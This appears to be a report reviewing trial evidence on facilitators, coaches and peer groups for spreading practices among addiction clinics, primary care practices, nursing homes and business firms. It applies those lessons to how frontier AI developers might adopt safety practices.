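According to the facilitator claim, the calls failed because nobody helped each clinic act on what it heard. A supporter of forums can reply that they failed because a monthly phone conference is a poor way to meet people, and that a better forum would have worked.

Learning sessions are the best evidence for this reply. They gave clinics no individual help on site, but waiting times fell by 3.5 days, about three-quarters of the reduction with coaching. Staff spent several days together away from their usual work, heard what other clinics had done, and made plans as a team. Quanbeck and colleagues thought such meetings would create some competition and make teams feel accountable to one another, as the workshops in Michigan seem to have done. If the result is real, a forum can change practice without sending anyone to visit its members, provided that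 they meet in this way.

However, the learning sessions included training as well as meetings between peers. Three coaches taught a set curriculum through lectures and small-group work. The sessions also didn't significantly raise the number of new patients, whereas coaching did.

Like the coaching calls, the group calls were monthly and led by coaches, so they didn't obviously offer too little contact. A coach could work in more than one group. Clinics in the coaching group also got a visit and a coach's undivided attention to their problems. A clinic that had done nothing since last month could keep quiet on a group call, or skip it and listen to the recording, but keeping quiet is much harder for the only clinic on the line. Quanbeck and colleagues expected clashes with other work to limit participation in the group calls. If many clinics stayed away, we can learn little from the trial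 about what the calls do for clinics that take part.

The trial is good evidence that individual help works better than a monthly group call, but it only weakly supports the claim that every platform needs a facilitator. To tell whether stronger contact or individual help explains the result, researchers would need to vary the two independently, for instance by testing clinic-run conferences with and without a coach afterwards.

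Every group received some support. The researchers used the calls group as their control because clinics could already join monthly phone conferences that a separate NIATx programme offered to the public. This makes the comparison between calls and coaching realistic, but nobody knows how the clinics would have done without any support. If waiting times were rising elsewhere, for example, the calls might have kept them steady.

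All the groups also had some outside attention. Research staff phoned every clinic once a month to check its waiting times, making more than 6,600 calls in total, and these repeated calls may have encouraged clinics to do better. State authorities, which regulate the clinics, recruited them, wrote them encouraging letters and praised them at meetings. Since this pressure was much the same in every group, it can't explain why coached clinics did better, but the trial also can't test the enforcement claim. Coaching might work less well where no regulator takes an interest.

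### Willing clinics and easy changes

The clinics volunteered, and 201 of the 648 eligible (31%) took part. Quanbeck and colleagues recruited the first 30 or so in each state fairly easily but then struggled, and the clinics that joined later were less enthusiastic. Larger clinics were more likely to enrol, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where is Quality Improvement Uptake Most Successful?*, and those whose staff thought that management supported the work were more likely to stay. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but only among clinics that had already decided they wanted to improve. We can't tell from the trial whether a coach would have changed the minds of the other 447.

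The changes were also relatively easy to make and attractive to clinics. To reduce waiting time, clinics chose from a list of about 15 practices, such as walk-in hours, double-booked appointments and less paperwork, which they could test on a few patients at a time. NIATx had tried its methods before the trial. The recruiters showed clinics how other programmes had gained financially, since a clinic that fills its empty slots can earn more. In Rogers's terms, the practices had a clear advantage, and clinics could try them on a small scale and see the results within weeks.

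Company A's incident reviews have few of these attractions. A coach could still help B adapt the procedure, perhaps more than she could help a clinic, because B would have more to adapt. But she would first have to persuade B to accept the burden, whereas in the trial the recruiters had largely persuaded the clinics before the coaches arrived.

Even willing clinics with good coaches don't always get results. Retention rose slightly in the three groups with meetings or coaches, according to the conference abstract, but too little to rule out chance. One possible reason is that clinics control their appointment schedules but not whether patients come back. The researchers blamed staff turnover and unstable revenue for limiting improvement in all four groups. The trial may also have missed a real benefit, since it could reliably detect only retention differences of about 7.5% or more.

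These outcomes also measure adoption only indirectly. A shorter wait suggests that a clinic changed how it worked, but it doesn't show which practice the clinic adopted or whether it used that practice for every patient.

### Two years later

Researchers reexamined data from 121 clinics in Michigan, New York and Washington State to see how many improvements remained two years after the support ended. Among clinics with usable figures, 31 of 76 (41%) had sustained a shorter wait, 20 of 75 (27%) better retention, and 32 of 114 (28%) more new patients. Only six of the 121 had sustained all three.

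Coaching made no clear difference here. The groups differed significantly only in waiting time, which changed less at clinics in the calls group. Thirty-six clinics sustained improvements in at least two outcomes: 12 in the calls group, 10 in learning sessions, 8 in the combination and 6 in coaching.

That order is the reverse of what the facilitator claim predicts, but it is probably luck. If the 121 clinics were split about evenly, each group had about 30, and we would expect nine clinics per group to sustain two or more improvements. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 2.5, so six and twelve are unremarkable. Still, nothing in the follow-up suggests that coached clinics sustained their improvements better.

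In surveys during the trial, staff in the combination group rated their clinics as better able to maintain changes, but the follow-up did not find that those clinics had maintained more of them.

The simplest reading is that a coach helps a clinic make a change, but keeping it up depends on things the coach doesn't control, such as staff turnover and funding. Eighteen months of help may also have been too short, or may have ended too abruptly. The trial didn't test whether continuing a little coaching after the main programme would have helped.

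### Later trials mostly test the parts together

Quanbeck and colleagues predicted that a trial of this size would be hard to repeat, and later trials in addiction treatment have mostly combined the components that NIATx 200 tested separately. One, on medication for opioid addiction, gave some organisations both coaching and a learning collaborative and others neither. Another, described in *Implementing integrated services in routine behavioral health care*, tested a package of a site visit, individual calls about every 40 days, two group calls and learning sessions. Trials like these can show whether a package works, but not whether the coaching or the meetings produced the effect.

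Garner, Zehner and colleagues (2017) planned a more precise comparison in *Testing the implementation and sustainment facilitation (ISF) strategy*. They would test facilitation as an addition to the existing strategy of the Addiction Technology Transfer Centers, a network that helps clinics take up new treatments. Any difference between the groups would then measure what the facilitator adds to the support clinics already have.

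## Facilitators who visit clinics and nursing homes

Coaches in the addiction trial visited each clinic only once. In primary care, facilitators often return every month for a year or more. Researchers call this work practice facilitation and have been comparing clinics with and without it since the early 1990s. Many of the facilitators are nurses or have a master's degree. They mostly help with routines that doctors accept but often forget, such as cancer screening, vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking.

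### A year with a facilitator

*A real-world stepped wedge cluster randomized trial of practice facilitation* (Liddy, Hogg and colleagues, 2015) describes a fairly typical plan for clinics in Ontario that treat people with heart disease or a high risk of it. Nurses first audit the records of 66 patients, counting how often the clinic did what the guidelines recommend, such as measuring blood pressure twice a year or noting whether the patient smokes. The facilitator then shows the doctors and their staff the results.

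Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic recorded whether patients smoked for only 30 of the 66 patients, and the doctors had guessed 60. The doctors and the facilitator work out why and set a goal of 55 by the summer. The facilitator brings tools that have worked elsewhere, such as a reminder in the patient's file or a list of high-risk patients, and helps adapt them to the clinic. If the doctors never have time to ask about smoking, the nurse who takes blood pressure might ask instead. Staff try this with a few patients and adjust it, in the same small cycles that hospital collaboratives use.

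The plan calls for a visit every four weeks in the first year. In the second year, visits drop to one every two or three months so that staff learn to run the new routine alone. In a more recent American trial, *Practice Facilitation and Peer Coaching for Uncontrolled Hypertension Among Black Individuals* (2024), facilitators also rated each clinic's progress every month out of 18 points, which made them partly assessors.

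Health researchers have built a theory around the facilitator's role, called PARIHS (Promoting Action on Research Implementation in Health Services). As Seers, Rycroft-Malone and colleagues (2018) explain in *Facilitating Implementation of Research Evidence (FIRE)*, the theory is that people's use of research depends on the strength of the evidence, the setting they work in and the help they get. A revised version, i-PARIHS (the "i" stands for "integrated"), treats facilitation as the active ingredient. The facilitator's job is to find and resolve conflicts between the new practice, the people who must use it and their surroundings. This is sensible advice, but the theory is hard to test because a defender can attribute any failure to the facilitator not adapting the approach well enough to the setting.

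### What 23 controlled studies found

The best-known evidence for facilitation is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of practice facilitation within primary care settings* (Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg, 2012), which combined 23 controlled studies, 20 of them randomised, covering 1,398 clinics. About half of the clinics had a facilitator. The overall effect size was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.68).

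An effect size of this kind is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much clinics differ from one another. It lets reviewers combine trials with different outcomes, such as mammograms and vaccinations. If clinics without a facilitator vaccinate an average of 50% of eligible patients, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect size of 0.56 means that clinics with a facilitator average about 11 points more (0.56 × 20 ≈ 11), or 61%. If vaccination rates follow a bell curve, the average clinic with a facilitator does better than about 71% of clinics without one.

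Baskerville and colleagues also state the result as clinics being 2.76 times as likely to adopt guidelines. This is misleading, because 2.76 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. SUPPORT Summaries' *Does practice facilitation in primary care settings improve adoption of evidence-based guidelines?* (2016) translates it into patients. If a clinic follows a recommendation for 20 patients in 100, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.76 gives 0.69, and

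0.69 / (1 + 0.69) ≈ 0.41,

or 41 patients in 100, about twice as many as before. A clinic that starts at 60 in 100 would reach 81, an increase of about a third. Both are large improvements, but neither is close to 2.76 times.

The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies with small effects were missing from the review and two statistical tests pointed to publication bias. The reviewers excluded 21 of the 44 eligible studies as too weak, which should make the result more trustworthy. Removing any single study changed the effect little, leaving it between 0.53 and 0.58. *Achieving change in primary care* reports that other reviews found similar benefits, though they probably drew on many of the same trials.

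The studies are also less clear about what caused the improvement. Nearly all the facilitators audited the clinics they visited and reported the results, 91% of the programmes included agreeing on goals, and 39% included reminder systems. A forum could send its members comparative figures and reminder software without sending a person. Baskerville and colleagues could not separate the effects of these tools from the effects of the visits.

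Eleven of the 23 programmes also held meetings between clinics. The simple average of their effect sizes is 0.74, against 0.59 for the other twelve. This difference is only weak support for forums, because the programmes with meetings also gave each clinic much more of a facilitator's time, about 29 hours on average against 11, and their estimates were less precise.

One of the 23 trials comes closer to comparing facilitators with meetings. In *Improving prevention systems*, McBride, Underbakke and colleagues (2000) invited all the clinics to a conference and then gave some of them a series of consultations. The effect size was 0.82, but the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 1.72, so the result is consistent with either a very large benefit from the visits or none.

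### How many clinics one facilitator can help

The programmes differed enormously in how much help they gave. Three examples from the supplementary table of Baskerville and colleagues show the range.

| Programme | Clinics per facilitator | Time with each clinic | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1992: a kit for helping patients stop smoking | 40 | Two visits of 15 minutes | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.54) |
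| Canada, 2001: 13 measures of preventive care | 8 | 33 meetings of 1¾ hours over 18 months | 0.98 (0.36 to 1.60) |
| United States, 2010: prevention, chronic care and a redesign of the whole clinic | 6 | Four or five meetings of six hours over 26 months | 0.04 (−0.69 to 0.77) |

Three features were associated with larger effects across the 23 studies. Programmes that tailored the help to each clinic had an average effect of 0.62, compared with 0.37 for those that did not report doing so. The effect was 0.008 higher for each extra hour of contact, or 0.2 higher for 25 extra hours, and 0.02 lower for each extra clinic per facilitator. The length of the programme was not associated with the size of the effect.

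The last figure implies a trade-off for whoever pays the facilitators. The average study had about 12 clinics per facilitator and an effect of 0.56, so a rough line through the results is

effect per clinic ≈ 0.80 − 0.02 × (clinics per facilitator).

A facilitator with 10 clinics would produce an effect of 0.60 in each, for a total of 6. One with 20 clinics would produce 0.40 in each, for a total of 8. With 30 clinics, the total falls back to 6. A health authority with hundreds of clinics might therefore assign 20 to each facilitator and accept a smaller effect in each clinic. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a serious failure at any of them could do great harm, so it makes more sense to maximise the effect at each company.

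These sums are valid only if the caseload itself caused the difference, and nobody assigned caseloads at random. Only five studies had 20 or more clinics per facilitator, and three of those used the same Dutch set-up of 15 one-hour visits, so something else about that programme might explain its modest results. The American redesign in the table had a small caseload and many hours of contact, but almost no measurable effect.

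Facilitators in large programmes have tended to have more clinics each than those in the early trials. *A practice facilitation-guided intervention in primary care settings to reduce cardiovascular disease* describes a New York programme that assigned 16 facilitators to 261 clinics and required at least 13 visits to each clinic in a year. That comes to about 212 visits per facilitator, or more than four a week. The 13 facilitators interviewed for *Managing urinary incontinence* (2026) worked with 270 clinics, about 21 each.

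### Disappointment in Ontario

Liddy and Hogg, two of the meta-analysis's three authors, also helped run the Ontario trial, which tested facilitation under ordinary conditions. Liddy and colleagues invited 434 eligible clinics, and 84 took part. The trial had a stepped design like Matching Michigan's, except that the researchers randomly chose which of nine districts would start first.

Facilitation did not improve care. At the start, clinics carried out about 64% of the recommended steps for their patients. After adjustment for the background trend and differences between patients, this score was 1.9 points lower in the first year of facilitation and 4.2 points lower in the second. The researchers had decided beforehand that a change of less than eight points would not matter clinically, and they doubt that the programme did any harm. Scores had been rising slightly in clinics still waiting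 for facilitation, so the size of the apparent decline depends on how well the statistical model accounted for that rise.

One explanation is that the clinics got much less help than planned. Facilitators meant to visit each clinic 13 times in the first year but averaged 6.6 visits, and no clinic received the full number. Doctors were willing to meet but couldn't find the time, and nobody paid them for the meetings. *A randomized trial of practice facilitation to improve the delivery* (Parchman, Noel and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar problem in a study of 40 small Texas clinics, where facilitators planned monthly visits but managed only six or seven in the year.

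The programme may also have asked for too much at once, since it covered heart disease, stroke, diabetes, kidney disease, and risks such as smoking. Because it used a single score, a decline in one area could offset an improvement in another. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known. A sponsor deciding whether to pay for facilitation should count the visits that didn't happen as part of the evidence, because its own facilitators would meet equally busy people.

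More encouraging results also need comparison groups. *Screening and Counseling for Unhealthy Alcohol Use in Primary Care Practices* (2026) reports that most participating clinics in North Carolina improved notably, despite the pandemic. But 11 of the 32 clinics had withdrawn before facilitation began, so those that remained may have been the more motivated ones. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (2025) summarises an older trial in which an outreach coordinator helped clinics reach patients with high blood pressure. These patients' upper reading fell by 10.1 points, compared with 9.1 points among patients who received the usual care.

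### EvidenceNOW and the value of adding peers

In 2015 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality launched EvidenceNOW, one of the largest attempts to improve primary care with outside support. Over three years, seven regional teams worked with 1,278 small clinics on prescribing aspirin, controlling blood pressure and cholesterol, and helping people stop smoking. The support combined facilitation with help extracting data, comparisons between clinics, learning collaboratives and links to community services. Because facilitation was combined with other support, the overall results can't show how much the facilitators contributed.

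Healthy Hearts Northwest, the part of EvidenceNOW in Washington, Oregon and Idaho, was designed to separate the effects of some of these kinds of support. Under the study protocol (Parchman, Fagnan and colleagues, 2016), every clinic got a facilitator, and the researchers randomly assigned clinics to also get shared learning with other clinics, visits from an educator, both, or neither. This let them test what contact with peers adds when a clinic has a facilitator.

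Clinics that received all three kinds of support were more likely to reach their blood pressure targets, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Supplemental Support in Primary Care Can Improve Health* (2019). But in the addiction trial, adding calls and meetings to coaching made almost no difference on average. The new result covers only the full package and one of several health measures, so it is limited evidence that forums and facilitators work better together. It can't show that either works alone, because *A Randomized Trial of External Practice Support to Improve Cardiovascular Risk Factors* (2019) had no group without a facilitator.

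### Nursing homes in four countries

The FIRE trial, which ran from 2010 to 2013, tested the theory behind facilitation more directly. Seers and colleagues randomly assigned 24 nursing homes in England, Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands to one of three groups. All the homes received recommendations on urinary incontinence care and a slide presentation on how to put them into practice, and the eight control homes received nothing else.

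Each of the other 16 homes was to choose a staff member as an internal facilitator. Facilitators in the type A programme attended a three-day course in setting goals and auditing care, then had 16 days of work and study over a year. Those in type B had a five-day course and 38 days over two years, with more emphasis on changing the home's culture. In both programmes, experienced facilitators supported them afterwards through monthly group phone calls and email, not regular visits. The design is therefore quite different from the Ontario plan, and its reliance on calls makes it closer to the weakest group in the addiction trial.

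The main outcome was how closely staff had followed the recommendations, according to residents' records. The researchers found no significant difference between the three groups.

| Average compliance, start → 24 months | Guidance only | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening residents for incontinence | 28.4% → 23.2% | 19.2% → 35.5% | 14.1% → 28.7% |
| Assessing them in detail | 37.5% → 34.4% | 34.6% → 44.6% | 35.3% → 45.9% |
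| Writing an individual treatment plan | 20.9% → 48.9% | 23.8% → 45.2% | 26.7% → 45.9% |

These averages are less discouraging than the main result. On screening and assessment, the homes with facilitators improved while the control homes got worse. The researchers' model did not directly compare these changes, because it used each group's average over all five measurements, including the one taken before the programme started. But the control homes gained most on treatment plans, and their apparent decline on the other two measures may be partly due to missing data. One Irish control home had no figures for the last round, and Irish homes generally scored higher than most others.

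The trial was also far too small. Its planners assumed that residents of the same home would be almost as different in their care as residents of different homes, with a correlation of 0.01. For screening the actual correlation was 0.545. With 18 residents in each home, the roughly 143 residents per group at the start provided only as much information as

143 / (1 + 17 × 0.545) ≈ 14

independent residents. The plan had allowed for the equivalent of about 270. FIRE therefore doesn't show that facilitation is useless, but it gives no support to the expectation that the longer and more ambitious programme would do better.

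### When facilitation fails

Most of the FIRE homes did not get the facilitation the trial was meant to test. *A realist process evaluation within the Facilitating Implementation of Research Evidence (FIRE)* (Rycroft-Malone, Seers and colleagues, 2018) draws on 372 hours of observation in the homes and interviews with hundreds of staff, residents and relatives. None of the eight type A homes carried out the plan it had made on the course, and only four completed a first audit of all the recommendations. Only one of the type B homes could show progress in the quality of its work.

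Staff turnover was one reason. Only six of the 16 homes had a facilitator who met the essential criteria and stayed to the end. Some facilitators fell ill or changed jobs, and their replacements had less training or none. When a manager left, the home often lost the person who had agreed to take part, and the successor had other priorities. AI companies also reorganise often, and a facilitator who relies on one sympathetic executive could lose months of work if that executive moves or leaves.

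Even managers who stayed could leave the project with too little time. The trial could pay for replacement staff, but homes struggled to find suitable people, and some facilitators could not get free even for a monthly call. Where managers protected this time, staff introduced new assessment forms or better monitoring of fluids. Regular inspections gave Irish managers another reason to take the project seriously. Outside pressure and help inside the home seem to have reinforced each other, as in some of the English intensive care units.

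Facilitators also needed standing. Some had formal authority through their job, while others had won their colleagues' respect through experience and persistence. Facilitators with neither struggled to change how other people worked.

In other homes the help didn't suit the facilitators. One had expected new methods for treating incontinence and lost interest when she found that the programme mainly taught her how to lead change. Others returned from the type B course inspired but didn't know where to begin. The group calls were in English, which many participants did not speak as a first language. Advice that sounded sensible on the calls could also be hard to use on the ward.

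Some practices may need an extra worker more than a facilitator. *Improving chronic disease prevention and screening in primary care* reports on the BETTER trial in Canadian primary care, which tested both. Facilitation for the whole clinic over seven months showed no clear benefit. But when clinics trained one of their own staff to hold dedicated prevention visits with patients, preventive care improved by 32.5% compared with the control group. For company B, the equivalent would be to assign an engineer to write the incident reviews, instead of helping busy engineers find time for them.

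Rycroft-Malone and colleagues report that the homes that received only written guidance did not use it, which is a problem for the platform claim. But those homes' treatment plans improved anyway, which makes it harder to credit facilitators with the same improvement elsewhere. Staff at one home admitted checking their records because they knew a researcher was coming. Expecting someone to look at the files may itself change what people write in them.

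The explanation that FIRE failed because homes didn't receive enough facilitation also deserves some suspicion. The people who designed and taught the two programmes co-wrote both papers, and some had helped develop the theory. Their account is detailed and often critical of their own work, but the trial included no comparison that could show whether better managers or more confident facilitators would have changed the result.

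### What lasts after the facilitator leaves

Few trials measured clinics long after support had ended. Two reports in the meta-analysis followed up earlier programmes and still found substantial benefits, with effect sizes of 0.59 for preventive care and 0.84 for cancer screening. Both programmes involved only four meetings per clinic. The cancer programme had set up a paper system for tracking screening, and a routine built into a clinic's forms may last longer than one that depends on somebody's enthusiasm.

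In FIRE, the type A homes received support for one year and the type B homes for two. During the second year, screening fell from 38.8% to 35.5% in the type A homes and from 44.4% to 28.7% in the type B homes, which were still receiving support. The larger fall may be due to chance because there were so few homes, but the results are not evidence that longer support preserves a gain. In the addiction trial, coached clinics were also no better than the others at keeping their improvements.

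Short trials can also miss benefits that appear late. *Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* describes a large trial in Vietnam in which trained lay workers helped community groups improve the care of newborns. Newborn deaths were significantly lower after three years. A sponsor who judged the work by its first few months might have stopped paying for it.

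## Peer groups and consultants among business firms

Hospitals and clinics seldom lose customers by telling others how they work, but AI companies might, so trials among business firms come closer to their situation. Economists have run such trials in China, Colombia and India. All three tested ordinary management practices, such as tracking costs, setting targets and evaluating staff, rather than safety practices.

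A firm that learns to budget better keeps the extra profit, but much of the benefit of a safety practice may go to outsiders, so the trials probably overstate how readily AI developers would adopt a demanding safety practice. The trials are better evidence on whether managers learn from other firms, how much they tell competitors, and whether new routines last.

### Monthly meetings in Nanchang

The largest trial took place in Nanchang, a city of about five million people in south-eastern China. Cai and Szeidl (2018, *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*) worked with the city's industry commission to invite firms less than about three years old to join business associations. About 5,400 firms were interested. The researchers selected 2,820, which had 36 employees on average, randomly assigned 1,500 of them to groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

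Each group was to meet monthly for a year, and attendance averaged 87%. Members usually took turns hosting, showed the others around their firm, and then spent hours discussing loans, hiring, suppliers, marketing and management. No consultant advised them. The commission chose one manager in each group to schedule the meetings, and a surveyor, typically a student, took notes. Managers who came to at least ten of the twelve meetings and answered the surveys earned a certificate that gave better access to some government services. Firms outside the groups could earn the same certificate just by answering the surveys.

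During the year of meetings, sales at firms in the groups rose 8.1% relative to firms left out. A year after the meetings ended, the gap was 10.3%. In both years, firms in the groups also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a set of questions about management. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average firm from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

After discussing management for a year, managers may have learnt to give better answers without changing how they manage. Cai and Szeidl therefore asked one worker at each of 739 firms how the firm treated its staff, for example whether it told people how they had performed. Firms in the groups scored higher on the workers' answers by the same 0.21 standard deviations. This is better evidence of adoption than most studies of forums can offer, though it covers only the management of staff.

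The mix of firms in a group also mattered. The researchers had varied it randomly, and a firm whose peers were 10% larger increased its sales by about 1% more and improved its management score more. Size is only a rough sign of a good peer, and nobody knows what the larger firms contributed. Groups made up entirely of small firms from the same sector had no clear benefit.

The sales figures are a poor guide to what a forum might do for AI developers, because the groups also helped managers find customers and suppliers. Only about a quarter of the new business links were between members of the same group, but members also recommended one another to outsiders. The management score is more relevant, and it improved modestly. Cai and Szeidl's 2016 working paper also reports that firms improved more in the areas their managers had discussed. This suggests that managers learnt from the conversations,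 although they may have raised topics they already planned to act on.

Repeated contact seems to have built trust. The researchers also sent 466 of the managers to a single meeting with people from other groups. By the end of the year, these managers were doing business with 1.2 more firms from their regular group than from the one-off meeting. In a hypothetical game, they entrusted nearly four times as much money to a member of their regular group as to someone they had met once.

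The Nanchang study is the strongest evidence so far for the platform claim. The addiction clinics that only joined monthly group calls showed no clear improvement, while the Nanchang firms improved without a consultant. But their managers met in person and saw one another's operations. Almost all of them also owned their firms, so they could order a change as soon as they heard a good idea, whereas Company B's head of safety would first have to persuade the head of training.

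### What managers told their competitors

Cai and Szeidl used the groups to test whether competition stops managers from sharing information. In February 2014 they phoned and texted randomly chosen managers about two little-known opportunities, a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000) for the firm and a savings product that paid the manager almost 7% a year. A competitor could use the grant to take customers, but a better savings account for its owner would not threaten other firms. In each group the researchers told none, half or 80% of the managers, and later asked everyone whether they had applied.

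Among managers whom the researchers had not told about the grant, having an informed member in the group raised the chance of applying by 29 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on competition. In groups with relatively few competitors it was 41 points, and in groups with more it was

41.1 − 21.2 = 19.9 points.

News of the savings product raised applications by about 35 points, and competition made no difference to this effect. Managers in competitive groups seem to have held back only the news that could hurt them if they shared it, because if they had simply talked less, both pieces of news should have spread less. Cai and Szeidl also cite an independent experiment in Ghana by Hardy and McCasland, in which a new weaving technique spread less where the experimenters had increased competition.

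Most members of the Frontier Model Forum compete with one another, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for them. Competition roughly halved the spread of the news. But a Nanchang firm loses little by helping one competitor because it still faces many others, while a frontier developer has only a handful of rivals and could lose much more. The kind of information also matters. A warning about a jailbreak is more like the savings product, since the developer that receives it can repair its model without taking anything from the developer that shared it. Details of how a developer trains its models are more like the grant.

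Applying for a grant is also a single, easy step, like adding a jailbreak to a set of tests. The experiment measured whether news spread, not whether a competitor would help with a routine that takes months to set up.

The groups may have persuaded managers to apply for the grant as well as informing them about it. Even among managers whom the researchers had told about the grant directly, those in groups were seven percentage points more likely to apply. Perhaps colleagues encouraged them, or their firms were growing and needed the money.

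Firms in more competitive groups did not gain significantly less from the meetings overall. Cai and Szeidl also considered whether the groups had raised profits by fixing prices, which antitrust law is meant to prevent among AI developers. They think this is unlikely, because colluding firms usually produce less, while these firms hired more people and spent more on inputs.

### Consultants for one firm or for several

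A trial among 159 Colombian makers of car parts, with 59 employees on average, compared consulting for one firm at a time with consulting for groups of firms (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020, *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*). Every firm first got a two-week diagnosis, in which specialists from a non-profit productivity centre rated 141 management practices and drew up an improvement plan. The researchers then randomly assigned 53 firms to individual consulting, 53 to group consulting, and 53 to no further help.

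Firms with individual consulting got 500 hours of help over about six months. Specialists in finance, production, logistics, marketing and staffing each trained the manager responsible for that area, then typically returned for four hours a week to help carry out the plan. The consulting cost $28,950 per firm.

In group consulting, three to eight firms from the same area signed an agreement to help one another improve. They took 40 hours of classes together and then had 92 four-hour sessions, usually away from their factories. When the topic was finance, each firm sent its finance staff. The consultants concentrated on practices that several firms needed to improve, and if one member already did something well, the group discussed its method in detail. Since the consultants couldn't watch firms make the changes, the firms brought photographs of the results. A consultant also visited each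 plant once a month.

Group consulting therefore gave each firm both a facilitator and peers. It cost $10,500 per firm because firms shared the consultants' time. With six firms in a group, the 408 hours come to

408 / 6 = 68 hours of consulting per firm,

plus the monthly visits, against 500 hours for a firm on its own.

Individual and group consulting seem to have improved management about equally. A year later, the control firms scored 56%, firms assigned to individual consulting scored 9.6 percentage points higher than that, and firms assigned to group consulting scored 8.5 points higher. These results include firms that dropped out. Dropping out was more common in the group programme, which 36 of 53 firms finished, compared with 46 of 53 for individual consulting.

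The group figure is less reliable than it looks because the researchers compared the groups with the control firms' ratings from a year earlier. A funding delay meant that the groups started more than a year late, and nobody rated the control firms in 2016. The control firms' average had risen from 47% in 2013 to 56% by 2015, about 4.5 points a year. If it kept rising at that rate, roughly half of the groups' gain was background trend. The researchers attribute the rise to the diagnosis and their own requests for data, so it may have been slowing.

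The productivity centre that supplied the consultants also rated the practices, although another organisation oversaw the ratings. Two standard management surveys, which covered fewer firms, showed smaller improvements that could be due to chance. The researchers consider those surveys too imprecise to be very informative.

The sales figures avoid these problems because they come from a compulsory national survey. The researchers found 120 of the 159 firms in the survey, 100 of them in every year from 2010 to 2018. In roughly the first three years after the programme, sales were 28% to 33% higher with group consulting than without help. The estimated increases with individual consulting were 5% to 13%, too small to distinguish from zero.

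Luck may explain why the cheaper programme did at least as well, since firms varied a lot and each programme had few of them. Another possibility is that members gave one another something the consultants couldn't. When asked about the main benefit a year later, members mentioned hearing how firms with similar problems had solved them. Firms tended to improve the practices that others in their group were improving, but having a member that was already excellent at a practice made no clear difference. Iacovone and colleagues see signs of joint learning in this. But the consultants taught each group the same topics, so its members might have improved the same practices without learning from one another. Groups without consultants would have helped to settle the question, but the trial had none.

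The consultants also recorded why firms had not already been using the recommended practices. In 72% of cases, the firm knew little about how to put the practice in place. In 58%, the consultants thought the owner wrongly believed it would be unprofitable. They blamed a shortage of money or staff in only 6%. Consultants tend to believe their advice is worth following, so the 58% figure may be too high. An AI developer that rejects a safety practice as unprofitable may be right, in which case better information would not change its mind.

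### Ten years later

*Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) uses government records to follow the Colombian firms until as late as September 2024. By then, 75% of the control firms were still in business, and the share was 13 percentage points higher among firms assigned to group consulting. If consulting made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The firms that started with the weakest management benefited most. Of these, 92% survived with group consulting and 56% without it.

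When closed firms are counted as having no sales, annual sales in 2021 and 2022 were 55% higher with group consulting, and profits were 48% higher. These estimates are very rough, with a 95% range for sales of about 2% to 108%. Individual consulting had smaller estimated effects, with sales 29% higher, but the true effects could be zero or as large as those of group consulting.

The better management also seems to have lasted. In national surveys for 2018 and 2020, the control firms used 36% of the listed practices, and the firms from the groups used 6 percentage points more. Firms that received individual consulting used only 0.7 points more than the control firms, though the difference between the two programmes could be due to chance. These surveys covered all the firms in the same years, so a background trend can't explain this result, though it might explain part of the first one.

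Interviews at nine of the more successful firms suggest why some practices survived. Managers kept practices they had built into internal systems, such as regular performance figures, and lost others when staff left. Five of the six interviewed firms that had been in groups were still in touch with other members, while none of those that had received individual consulting reported working with peers. The researchers compare the groups to having a friend at the gym. This is plausible, but they chose to interview firms that had grown and were exporting, so they didn't hear from groups that had failed.

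Consultants do not always help. UNSW BusinessThink's *Maximising management consulting* describes another Colombian programme, which aimed to make 200 firms in 13 sectors more productive and better at exporting. Iacovone and colleagues report that its effects were null or negative.

### Intensive help in Indian textile plants

The Colombian government wanted to know whether it could repeat the success of an earlier trial in India at a lower cost. Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom and his colleagues ran a randomised experiment with a global consulting company at 28 plants belonging to 17 cotton-weaving firms. According to Iacovone and colleagues, the Indian plants that received intensive help used 26 percentage points more of the recommended practices and became 17% more productive. Bloom's team paid a discounted $75,000 per firm for advice with a market price of up to $250,000.

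Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received help had dropped about half the practices they had adopted, but there was still a large gap in practices between them and the control plants. The most common reasons for dropping a practice included a change of manager and the directors' lack of time, much as in the nursing homes of the FIRE trial. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of business support, concludes that small gains from a diagnosis alone may last less well than large gains from intensive help. This is a reason to doubt that an assessor who delivers a report and leaves will change a developer's practices for long.

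The researchers also found that few of the practices had spread from one firm to another. Within firms, many had spread to plants that the consultants had not worked with, and these plants ended up using about as many of the practices as the plants that got help, according to another summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. Plants of the same firm share directors and have no reason to keep secrets from one another.

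If AI companies behave similarly, a facilitator who helps one team at a developer may eventually influence its other teams, but other developers will need their own help or some regular contact. The Indian programme advised firms individually rather than in peer groups, so it is not evidence against forums. Its results suggest that a good practice may not reach competitors unaided, but with only 17 firms, this conclusion is tentative.

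### What the firms saw, risked and paid

The table puts the programmes side by side. Iacovone and colleagues supply the Indian figures.

| Programme | Contact with other firms | Cost per firm to the organisers | Improvement in management (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanchang, peer groups | Monthly visits to one another's firms | About $400 for recruiting and arranging meetings | 0.21 |
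| Colombia, group consulting | Shared sessions, with photographs of changes | $10,500 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Colombia, individual consulting | None arranged | $28,950 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| India, individual consulting | None arranged | $75,000 at the discounted rate | 1.58 |

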